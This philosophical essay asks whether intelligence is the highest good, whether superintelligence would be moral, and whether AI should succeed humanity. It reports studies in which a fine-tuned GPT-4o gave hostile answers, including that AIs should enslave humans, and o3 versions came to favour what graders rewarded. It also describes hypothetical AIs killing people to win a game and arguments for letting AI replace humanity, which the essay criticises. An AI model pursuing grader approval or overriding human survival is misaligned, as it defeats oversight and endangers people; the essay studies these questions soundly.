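Sleep saves energy, but not much. In 2011 Christopher Jung and colleagues found that people who lay awake all night used about 134 more kilocalories over the day than when they slept. At that rate, three fewer hours of sleep would use about 50 more kilocalories, less than a slice of bread provides. That saving might have mattered in a famine, but it matters little to someone with plenty of food. Sleep may also have kept people out of danger when they could do little in the dark. Both benefits are examples of changed trade-offs,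 and if sleep had no others, the pill would be promising. Natural selection has had no time to respond to electric light, which has been common for only five or six generations. Even with a 10% advantage, the dark moths in the earlier example needed about fifty generations to reach half of the population.

But sleep also helps the brain store memories and seems to help it clear waste, and we need both as much as our ancestors did. For this reason Bostrom and Sandberg are warier of drugs that reduce sleep than of treatments whose only drawback is that they use more calories. The pill stops people from feeling tired, but they might still need the sleep.

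Natural selection could probably have reduced our sleep. Two wild elephants tracked in Botswana slept about two hours a day, so a large mammal with a large brain can evolve to sleep very little. The evidence in humans is less clear. In 2009 Ying-Hui Fu's laboratory reported that a mother and daughter with a rare mutation slept about six and a quarter hours a night, nearly two hours less than relatives without it. But a 2022 study of more than 190,000 people by Michael Weedon and colleagues found no link between the reported short-sleep mutations and unusually short sleep.

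A difference between fitness and what we value doesn't explain much here either. People who stayed awake three more hours could have spent some of that time looking after children or, on moonlit nights, hunting. This would probably have increased their fitness unless losing sleep harmed them in some other way, which makes it more likely that sleeping less does some harm we haven't noticed.

Several explanations remain plausible, some favouring the pill and others counting against it. In such cases, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend taking the gamble if the odds are good enough, and otherwise looking for more evidence or giving up the idea. They don't think their method can replace clinical trials, but it can help researchers choose what to test. They could check whether people who take the pill still form memories normally and whether waste builds up in their brains, and then follow them for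 many years.

Even good trials would not settle whether to take the pill. Suppose they showed a one in ten chance that it would bring on dementia five years early. Someone who cared only about having more clear-headed waking hours would take it, because she would gain almost nine years and lose half a year on average. Someone else might refuse because she dreads dementia more than she wants extra time. Evolutionary biology can't show that either of them is wrong.

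The pill would also affect people who did not want it. Desmond argues in *In Service to Others* that people often seek enhancements to raise their social status, and that an apparent mismatch between people and modern life may be a reason to change society rather than people. If a law firm promotes whoever works the longest hours, the first lawyers to take the pill will get ahead of their colleagues. Once every lawyer takes it, the advantage disappears, as it would if everyone grew taller, but they may all be working three hours longer. The firm could avoid this by promoting people on a different basis.

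## Can intelligence be the highest good?

People who no longer look to evolution for their goals may still choose intelligence as a goal. They may even consider it the highest good. If it is, we should enhance our minds or build better ones regardless of evolutionary history.

The highest good, or *summum bonum*, is the thing for whose sake everything else is worth pursuing. It must meet two conditions. First, it must have final value, meaning that it is worth wanting for its own sake. If we wanted it only for what it brings about, that result would be the higher good. Second, we must be able to rank everything else by it, so that someone choosing between two careers or two laws could in principle work out which serves it better. Money fails the first condition because we want it for what it buys, although people can put a price on almost anything. Friendship meets the first condition but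 fails the second, because it can't settle many choices, such as where to build a hospital.

People usually praise intelligence for its uses. Clever people design vaccines and bridges, and a cleverer species might design better ones. But someone who wants intelligence for the sake of vaccines cares more about health than about intelligence.

### Perfectionism and a teenager's wager

Intelligence would be the highest good if the universe had the purpose Kurzweil describes and we had to share it, but he gives no good reason to believe either. A more careful case comes from *perfectionism*, the view that a good life consists in developing and using the capacities central to human nature. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a flute player's good lies in playing well, so a human being's good must lie in doing well whatever is distinctive of human beings. Plants also grow and animals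 also perceive, but only humans reason, so he placed our good in the excellent use of reason. In the last book of the *Ethics* he ranked contemplation above every other activity, partly because people love it for its own sake.

The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka developed a detailed modern version of perfectionism in his 1993 book *Perfectionism*. He values bodily capacities, knowledge and carrying out plans, and judges knowledge partly by how much it explains. A physicist who understands one law behind thousands of facts therefore has better knowledge than someone who has memorised a telephone directory. This gives us a reason to value intelligence for itself.

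Neither Aristotle nor Hurka treats intelligence alone as the highest good. Aristotle's good life also needs courage, justice and friends, and Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* (2011) lists pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and love as separate goods. A headache is bad even if it never interferes with anyone's work, so the use of our capacities cannot be the only thing that matters. Perfectionists also start from human nature, so they would need a further argument for replacing it with something more intelligent.

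Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, once hoped that a superintelligence would discover the highest good for us. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In essays on the website Read the Sequences, he recalls being told that being good takes wisdom, not intelligence, and dismissing this as denial. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and nobody could explain even a simple puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee, so he concluded that a superintelligence would be supremely moral.

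Read the Sequences recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky, while still in his teens, set out in 1997 to prove that creating a superintelligence was right. He began by asking whether life has any meaning. If it does, he thought, a superintelligence will find that meaning better than we can. If it doesn't, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by building one. He concluded that we should build one either way.

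Yudkowsky later wrote, in Read the Sequences' *That Tiny Note of Discord*, that he had mistakenly equated what is right with what an argument could compel any mind to accept. A child's pain may be worth preventing even if no such argument exists. The wager leaves out this possibility, in which a machine that didn't care about pain could destroy a great deal that matters. On his own website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

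### What Legg and Hutter measure

Whether we can rank everything else by intelligence depends on what intelligence is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, compared many definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

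- *π* is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. A program can be an agent, and so can a person pushing buttons.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a maze. After each action it sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, with probabilities that depend on what has happened so far.
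- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total can never exceed 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate.
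- *Υ*(*π*), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In an invented example, two environments have complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other scores about 0.106. An agent with expected rewards of 0.4 and 1.0 scores about 0.081. The first agent is more intelligent by this measure, although its rewards add up to less. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it could only play chess.

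Nobody can calculate the full score, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify the weights. The choice of weights matters because the second agent would score higher if we gave both invented environments the same weight.

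A bigger problem with making intelligence the highest good is that the rewards come from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If the game paid for wrong guesses instead, the best guess would be zero or two, either of which is wrong three quarters of the time. An intelligent agent learns to play both games well, but has no basis for thinking that either is the right one to play.

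One environment might reward a robot nurse whenever a patient recovers, and another whenever a patient dies. The programs describing the two environments would be almost equally long, so the measure would give the environments almost equal weight. An agent with a very high score would be excellent at healing patients in the first and at killing them in the second. So although the measure can rank agents, they can't use it to choose a goal.

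A defender could answer that we should treat intelligence as a quantity to produce and prefer whichever future contains more of it. That would let us rank possible futures, but we would still have to ask whether the ranking is a good one.

### A brilliant world and a happy one

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore tested whether a thing has final value by imagining that it existed entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would still be good. This excludes the thing's uses, which might otherwise distort our judgement. He compared two worlds that nobody could ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist.

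We can imagine two worlds that will never affect each other or anyone else. One is full of machines that can achieve almost any goal in almost any environment. They have proved every theorem they set out to prove, but they experience nothing, so their world has no joy or love. The people in the other world are rather dull and never get beyond simple arithmetic, but they enjoy their meals, sing together and are fond of their children. The machines are far more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure, yet most people would surely think it better for the happy world to exist.

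Our evolutionary history may well make us favour joy and love. If that makes our preference for them suspect, then, as Street's dilemma suggested, our admiration for intelligence is suspect for the same reason.

A better objection is that the comparison is unfair, because intelligence may be worth having only when someone is conscious of using it. Moore would have some sympathy with this, since he believed that a whole can be worth much more than the sum of its parts, and that knowledge has little or no value alone but adds greatly to the value of other things, such as the enjoyment of beauty. We can therefore change the example so that the people in both worlds are equally happy, but only those in one world understand why the stars shine. Many would choose the world with more understanding, which would give them reason to count understanding as one good among others.

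If intelligence were the highest good, it would outrank every other good. Suppose a treatment made everyone slightly more intelligent but also gave them a permanent toothache that did not affect their thinking. On this ranking, we ought to give everyone the treatment despite the pain. John Stuart Mill's view that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied does not support the ranking. Mill held that view because Socrates knows pleasures that the fool has never had, and the treatment offers only a little more intelligence.

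### Is love a better candidate?

Ted Peters instead proposes love as the highest good, meaning a Christian ideal of care for others and for the common good that extends far beyond romance or family feeling. In the article on transhumanism discussed earlier, he argues that greater intelligence could make evil more destructive, whereas greater love increases compassion and peace at any level of intelligence. In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (Peters, 2022), he holds that a technologically advanced intelligence would still be morally ambiguous.

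He is right about intelligence, since a cleverer poisoner is more dangerous. His claim about love is less secure. For centuries, devoted parents let doctors bleed their sick children because nobody knew that it did more harm than good. Better medical knowledge would have helped those children in a way that more love could not.

A person can think that love has great final value without relying on theology. Moore, who was not a believer, counted personal affection among the greatest goods. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Michael Prinzing makes secular use of the idea by proposing that an AI be instructed to love humanity. He is trying to avoid what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI carries out its goal literally and disastrously. An AI that had to make people smile, for example, might paralyse their faces in a smile, which an AI that loved us would presumably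 not do.

But love is hard to treat as the *highest* good without a further view of what is good for people. A father who loves his daughter wants her to be healthy and happy, and perhaps to understand the world. If the only good anyone could wish for another person were that they love others, nobody would have a reason to wish anyone good health. Peters's theology supplies a further view. If the best thing for every person is to be united with God, then people who love one another know what to hope for. A secular reader has to treat love as one good alongside the others that loving people want for each other.

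### Cleverness and wisdom

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests that "efficiency" would be a better name for it. Aristotle had an older term, *deinotēs*, usually translated as "cleverness", for the ability to find and carry out whatever promotes a given goal. He thought cleverness admirable when the goal is noble and mere villainy when it is not.

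*“Superintelligence” as Caricature* (2026), a conference paper, argues that Bostrom's claims are really about this kind of cleverness. It draws on the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams, for whom excellence consists in resembling God. On this account, cleverness is an excellence mixed with a deficiency, so we can't properly attribute it to God. People who enhance it would become caricatures of God, with some features exaggerated at the expense of others. That conclusion depends on the theology, but an atheist can still accept the comparison with Aristotle and say that, if the machines of the brilliant world are only clever, they lack much of what we admire in intelligent people.

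Defenders of intelligence can best reply that cleverness alone is not real intelligence. According to *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, telling better from worse is part of intelligence, and a system that pursues arbitrary goals very efficiently has only a narrow skill. Ordinary speech gives this some support, since we might hesitate to call a man intelligent if he spent his life brilliantly pursuing something worthless.

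If we accept the definition, intelligence includes wisdom, and it is much more plausible that we should want as much of it as possible. But a wise person is wise partly because she recognises what is worth having, and that can't all be wisdom. Plato raised this difficulty in the *Republic*. Some people say the good is knowledge, he wrote, but when asked what it is knowledge of, they have to answer that it is knowledge of the good.

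Redefining "intelligence" as wisdom also makes it harder for transhumanists to argue that intelligence is growing. Larger brains, faster computers and better test scores are evidence of greater cleverness, so they can't show that wisdom is increasing or that the next generation of machines will have more of it. A writer who uses the narrow meaning to predict progress and the broad one to praise it is praising something other than what was predicted.

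### Would a superintelligence find the right goals?

Perhaps we don't need to know the highest good. If a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and adopt the right goals, as the young Yudkowsky expected, we could build the machine and let it answer the question.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* implies that we can't rely on this. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach, or to making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it does not imply that most superintelligences would have bad goals, or that engineers could easily give one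 good goals.

He supports the thesis partly with Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. But he doesn't rely on Hume, because even if some beliefs can move us by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them.

A machine would also usually have a reason to keep the goal it already has. In a short summary of his work, Leonard Dung gives the example of someone who wants their football team to win. They should avoid coming to want something else, because they might then join the other side. The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström describes an exception in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). A more powerful AI captures one that wants only paperclips. It offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every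 paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive changes its goal because it wants the paperclips to exist.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two ways. When they say that a machine could escape our control, they mean a general intelligence like ours, only greater. When they say that it could have any goal, they mean skill in pursuing a given goal. A general intelligence can step back from its task, as an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. People who fear superintelligence suppose that a vastly improved Go program could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things are more important than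 winning at Go.

Häggström replies that the program could consider that thought but might not accept it. More intelligent minds accept fewer false claims, such as that the moon is made of cheese. If "more important" means "more useful for winning at Go", the claim that something is more important than winning is false. If it means "more important for human happiness", the claim is true, and the program would know this but have no reason to act on it.

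Häggström's defence answers the charge that the critics draw an arbitrary line between thoughts the machine can have and thoughts it can't. He admits that the defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal such as winning at Go. That assumption would be false if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them, and any mind that knew them would act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't claim to have ruled this out.

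Müller and Cannon can also point out that people sometimes revise their deepest goals. But people care about many things at once. A banker who gives up money for her family probably already cared about them. We can't infer from such cases that a machine with only one goal would find a reason to abandon it.

### Could coherence lead a machine to ethics?

The philosopher Steve Petersen offers a more ambitious argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). Programmers can't write out a complicated goal in full. Even a goal of making paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold any paper. The AI would have to settle many such details itself, and it would need a standard for doing so. If that standard is some further goal, that was its final goal all along. Without any standard, its choices would be arbitrary. Petersen proposes that the AI could seek coherence,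 adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed.

Coherence seems to rule out some goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, though he minds it as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Petersen discusses Street's version, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day arrives, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. Her goals on Tuesday conflict with her goals on other days. A machine whose goal is always to make paperclips has no such conflict.

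Petersen therefore needs more than consistency over time. He points out that software can copy itself, so an AI would see no sharp line between its own future and that of its successors. It would also see itself as a successor of its designers, and would take their goals into account when working out its own. The designers wanted paperclips for holding paper, and nobody can use them for that in a world without paper or people. The designers' goals are also connected with other people's. A mind that tried to make its goals cohere with everybody's would be doing something very close to ethics.

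The backward step is the weakest. People who learn that natural selection shaped them to reproduce don't conclude that they should become sperm donors. Petersen could reply that designers have goals and natural selection doesn't, but a woman whose parents raised her to be a lawyer can understand exactly what they wanted and still coherently choose to become a gardener. Two minds can also differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims at as much suffering as possible.

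Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%, and he accepts that a machine with a simple goal that it did not have to learn might be very dangerous. He was right that engineers would not write out complicated goals in advance, since today's language models acquire their aims through training. But training changes a model's behaviour directly, without requiring the model to reflect on whether its aims cohere.

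### Knowing what is good and caring about it

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that much of this debate confuses moral understanding with moral motivation. Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence and goals, so it allows that a superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner in the world while caring only about paperclips. Such a system could still write excellent papers on ethics and give people sound advice.

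One objection comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected with learning to respond to evidence in general. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's moral abilities without damaging its other abilities. Dung correctly replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation, but the two may still usually develop together, as they seem to in most children.

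Others argue that moral knowledge is enough to motivate. *Moral internalism*, in its strong form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. If this is true, and there are objective moral truths that a superintelligence would know, then it seems that it would have to want to act on them. In a 2020 survey, 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, so at most 41% could hold both views. Dung thinks that believers in objective moral truths are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the overlap smaller.

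His main reply grants both views. A professor of ethics might always give the right answer about what she ought to do, yet never feel the slightest inclination to do it. A strong internalist would not deny that she could exist, but would say that she isn't making a sincere moral judgement and is only using the word "ought" as other people use it. He would have to say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism would therefore determine how to describe the machine without preventing it from killing.

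An internalist could answer that such a machine lacks some moral knowledge and so isn't a superintelligence. That may be right if superintelligence requires every kind of understanding. But a machine that predicted and planned much better than we do could be dangerous without meeting that definition.

Dung also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that few great scientists of the last century supported the Nazis, which suggests that intellect brings moral insight. Dung mentions Werner Heisenberg as an exception. The physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark are clearer exceptions, since both won Nobel Prizes and were enthusiastic Nazis. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish, and needed no special insight to oppose a government that was persecuting them. Even if brilliant people do tend to have better politics, they share most of their motives with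 everyone else. They may use their intelligence to work out how to protect people they already care about, and a machine might not care about anyone.

### Do more capable models have better aims?

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become safer and more moral as they improve. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, seems to offer some support for this, since Anthropic described it as the most robustly aligned model it had yet released, and it was also one of the most capable. But companies work on their models' behaviour as well as their abilities, so we would expect both to improve whether or not one causes the other.

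Experiments that change a model's aims without making it much more capable are more informative. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. Training this narrow is unlikely to have changed the model's general intelligence as much as it changed its behaviour.

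Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested something closer to Petersen's idea the same year. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, for instance, valued lives in some countries well above lives in others. This suggests that a model's preferences can become more consistent without becoming fair. But the results are weak evidence about how models would act, because their answers to forced choices can change with the wording.

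Training for ability can also make aims worse. In the o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, later versions from a run without safety training gave more weight to what the grader rewarded than earlier versions did.

None of these models is a superintelligence, and Dung leaves open whether engineers could produce a superintelligence's abilities by rewarding just anything. Perhaps only a limited range of rewards would work, and a superintelligence's goals would then be less arbitrary than counting sand. But that range could easily include the grader's approval, since a model can pursue approval in almost any kind of training.

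## Should humanity make way for machines as the next stage of evolution?

AI successionism is the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that we should let it replace us. Successionists want more than machines that help people or merge with them, and could accept human extinction if what followed were good enough. They often describe this replacement as the next step in evolution, but they also give reasons unrelated to evolution.

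### Who holds this view?

The most distinguished successionist is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who in 2025 received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. In the abstract of his UCLA talk *The future of AI* (2026), he called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said we should embrace it. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good".

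Sutton was more guarded in his comments for an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that nothing is sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. He thought it would be OK *if* we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

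The views of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, are known mostly from other people's accounts. He reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounts Page arguing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution", and that we should let the best minds win.

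Musk now sounds closer to Page. In a 2014 post quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over to it. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions to the post, including that of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. But Musk did not say that humans should die out, and he still warns about the dangers of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

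In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether we should pass the flame to a better carrier. Some guests hoped to merge with machines, and a researcher from a major AI company said he was okay with humans not surviving, because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit.

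These reports cover few people, and of Sutton, Page and Musk, only Sutton has set out the view at length in public. Samuel does not say how many people attended the symposium, and some of those she met did not call themselves successionists. She argues that the view is not fringe, partly because employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. But attendees may disagree with a meeting's theme, and one of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, did. The Wall Street Journal essay calls successionism a "niche position", and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told its author that believers are few but hold very influential positions. Lanier was judging from conversations rather than a survey, but his estimate fits the other reports best.

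### Is succession inevitable?

Successionists make three separate claims: that succession is inevitable, that it continues evolution, and that the machines would be better or happier than we are. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton defended the claim of inevitability in four steps:

1. Humanity has no government or shared point of view that could settle how the world should be run.
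2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Steps 2 and 3 look far more plausible than they did a few years ago. Step 1 is true, but countries can ban something without agreeing on how to run the world. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments that agreed about little else began to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be much harder to give up, because it promises more profit and military power than those chemicals did. Step 4 fits the history of humans and other apes better than it fits human politics, where, for example, politicians decided whether to use the atomic bomb that physicists had designed.

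Sutton's conclusion is also broader than successionism. He says that power will pass either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, and in the second case some of our descendants would still be in charge. As with the e/acc forecast, certainty that machines will replace us would not be a reason to help them do it.

Sutton told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, but encouraged people to think positively about it, partly because he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel answered that someone in early twentieth-century Russia who agreed that the tsar was governing badly would still have wanted to know what kind of change he was being asked to support.

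### Does succession continue evolution?

Sutton divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, planets that can give rise to life, and designed entities. Living things are replicators, he says, and can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. He expects people to understand the minds they design, so they can change those minds faster and in more ways, and he expects those minds to design others. He thinks we should be proud to bring about this transition.

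This is the successionists' only argument from evolution, and "evolution" here is broad enough to include the formation of stars. Sutton would need to add the premise that later stages deserve our support before concluding that we ought to help bring about the next one. But astronomers expect a later stage in which the last stars have burned out, and nobody would feel obliged to hasten it.

Sutton's sequence of stages does not show that humanity has to make way for machines. Stars kept shining after planets formed, and bacteria still exist billions of years after they first appeared. If designed minds are the next stage in the same sense, they could exist alongside us. Sutton's account also makes AI an odd continuation of biological evolution, since he expects design to replace replication, which natural selection depends on.

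In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes Ginevra Davis, who wrote *The Silicon Man*, as saying that "man evolved to mine the silicon". But natural selection has no plans. We can use our hands to mine silicon or play the piano, but they did not evolve for either purpose.

T. H. Huxley observed that the word "fittest" suggests "best". Page's advice to let the best minds win risks the same confusion, because the minds that win may not be the wisest or happiest. To give the wisest minds a chance, we might have to restrain their rivals.

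Sutton himself says it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them, which implies that evolution has not made them our heirs.

### Would the machines be better or happier?

Faggella's argument about the flame of consciousness does not depend on evolution. Suppose astronomers received a radio signal from a distant star with instructions for building minds unrelated to anything on Earth. If these minds would be far happier and kinder than we are, his case for passing them the flame would be just as strong. He would have no case for passing it to our own machines if they lived in constant misery, even if they were undeniably the next stage of evolution.

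Successionists who argue this way need a theory of value for comparing a future with people to one without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same resources could support either 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 10, or a trillion machine minds, each with a welfare of 8.

| Theory | What it counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | The sum of welfare: 100 billion for people, 8 trillion for machines | Replace people |
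| Average view | Welfare per individual: 10 for people, 8 for machines | Keep people |
| Person-affecting view | Gains and losses to those who exist, or will exist whatever we do | Keep people |

On the person-affecting view, replacement would be terrible for the people who died, but not building the machines would deprive no one. So a successionist who argues from the number of happy machines has to defend something like the total view, which many philosophers reject.

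Even the total view gives little support to replacing *everyone*. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered software minds that get much more happiness than people do from the same resources. They compared giving these minds everything with giving them 99.99% and leaving humans 0.01%. On the total view, the compromise is about 99.99% as good. It could also be very good for humans, because a civilisation of digital minds might be so rich that a tiny share of its wealth would exceed everything people have now. The Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines could leave us our sunlight and still have almost all of the Sun's energy.

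Successionists also need evidence that machines would have experiences, and the leading theories of consciousness disagree about whether they would. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information that it makes available at once to many of its processes, such as memory, speech and planning. Engineers could presumably build software that does this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Asking the machines doesn't settle the matter, because a language model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

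If machines turned out to feel nothing, passing Faggella's flame to them would put it out. Suppose a civilisation of happy machines would be ten times as good as ours, but there is only a 5% chance that machines can be happy. On a simple calculation, replacing ourselves would have an expected value of half a human civilisation, so we should refuse. If the machines' civilisation would be a thousand times as good, the same calculation would favour replacing ourselves.

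In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy minds should care much more about safety than speed. He estimated that reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. So even someone committed to machines replacing humanity has a strong reason to wait until we understand consciousness better.

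A successionist can rightly answer that we don't treat other people as machines, even though we can't prove they are conscious. But other people have brains like ours and came to talk about their feelings in the same way we did, and we have no such evidence about computers. Our uncertainty is also a reason not to mistreat AIs that might be conscious, but we can treat them decently without letting them replace us.

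### "More valuable to whom?"

Samuel replies to the claim that a better species should take our place by asking, "more valuable to whom?" She thinks value is always value *to someone*, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to Sutton's suggestion that we should "take the point of view of the universe", because the universe has no point of view from which it would matter if intelligence stopped growing.

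A successionist can reply that the lives of conscious machines would be valuable to the machines themselves. A stranger's life is valuable mainly to her and those who love her, but that still gives me a reason to pull her out of a river. So Samuel's question does not justify ignoring machines that already exist and have feelings. It is a stronger objection to creating them as our replacements, because if we never build them, there will be nobody to whom their lives would have been valuable.

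Some successionists would dispute that difference. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would live for a year in agony. If a child's future misery can be a reason not to create her, then perhaps a child's future happiness should be a reason to create her. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades. But even people who accept the argument seldom think that a couple must have another child whenever the child would be happy, let alone that the couple must die to make room for her.

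### May we favour our own kind?

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. For Singer, it means giving less weight to a being's interests just because of its species. If a machine could feel pain, Singer's principle would require us to count its pain equally with similar human pain. But we would also have to count human interests, including the interest in staying alive. A person who refuses to die so that a machine can have her resources is not a speciesist in this sense, any more than she would be a racist for refusing to die for someone of another race.

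The philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality more boldly in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that things will never improve in our part of the universe until we are gone. He thought that a human who weighed their case impartially would have misunderstood the situation, and that the right question to ask such a person was "Which side are you on?" In his view, we may stand up for one another without first showing that humans matter most to the universe.

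Successionists can object that racists also talk of standing up for their own kind. The objection shows that partiality must have limits. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter's music lessons, but she may not poison another girl to improve her daughter's chances in a competition. Similarly, partiality could permit us to refuse to build our replacements, or to defend ourselves against them, without permitting us to torture conscious machines for fun.

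Those who favor making way for machines can also argue that our descendants ten thousand years from now may share so few of our customs and beliefs that we have no reason to prefer them to machines. Someone who cares only about her own values may have no such reason. But G. A. Cohen, in an essay published in 2011, argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. A man whose old dog is slow and half blind doesn't usually want to exchange it for a healthier one. People who feel this way about humanity can accept that it will change gradually and still not want machines to replace it.

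Sutton prefers to compare AIs to children, and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents would not want one, but they do stop their children from hurting other people, and they don't expect to be killed to make room for their children. Patel suggests that we could instead try to give AIs good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubts that there are values we can all agree on, but adds that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

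That condition rules out most forms of succession, since billions of people would have to agree. The one possibility left is that people freely choose, over many generations, to leave behind machines instead of children. Nobody would be killed or coerced, so no one could object on grounds of self-defence or the rights of existing people. Someone who accepted Cohen's argument could still regret the loss of humanity, much as people regret the loss of a language whose last speakers chose to raise their children in another.

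### Posthuman descendants or new machines?

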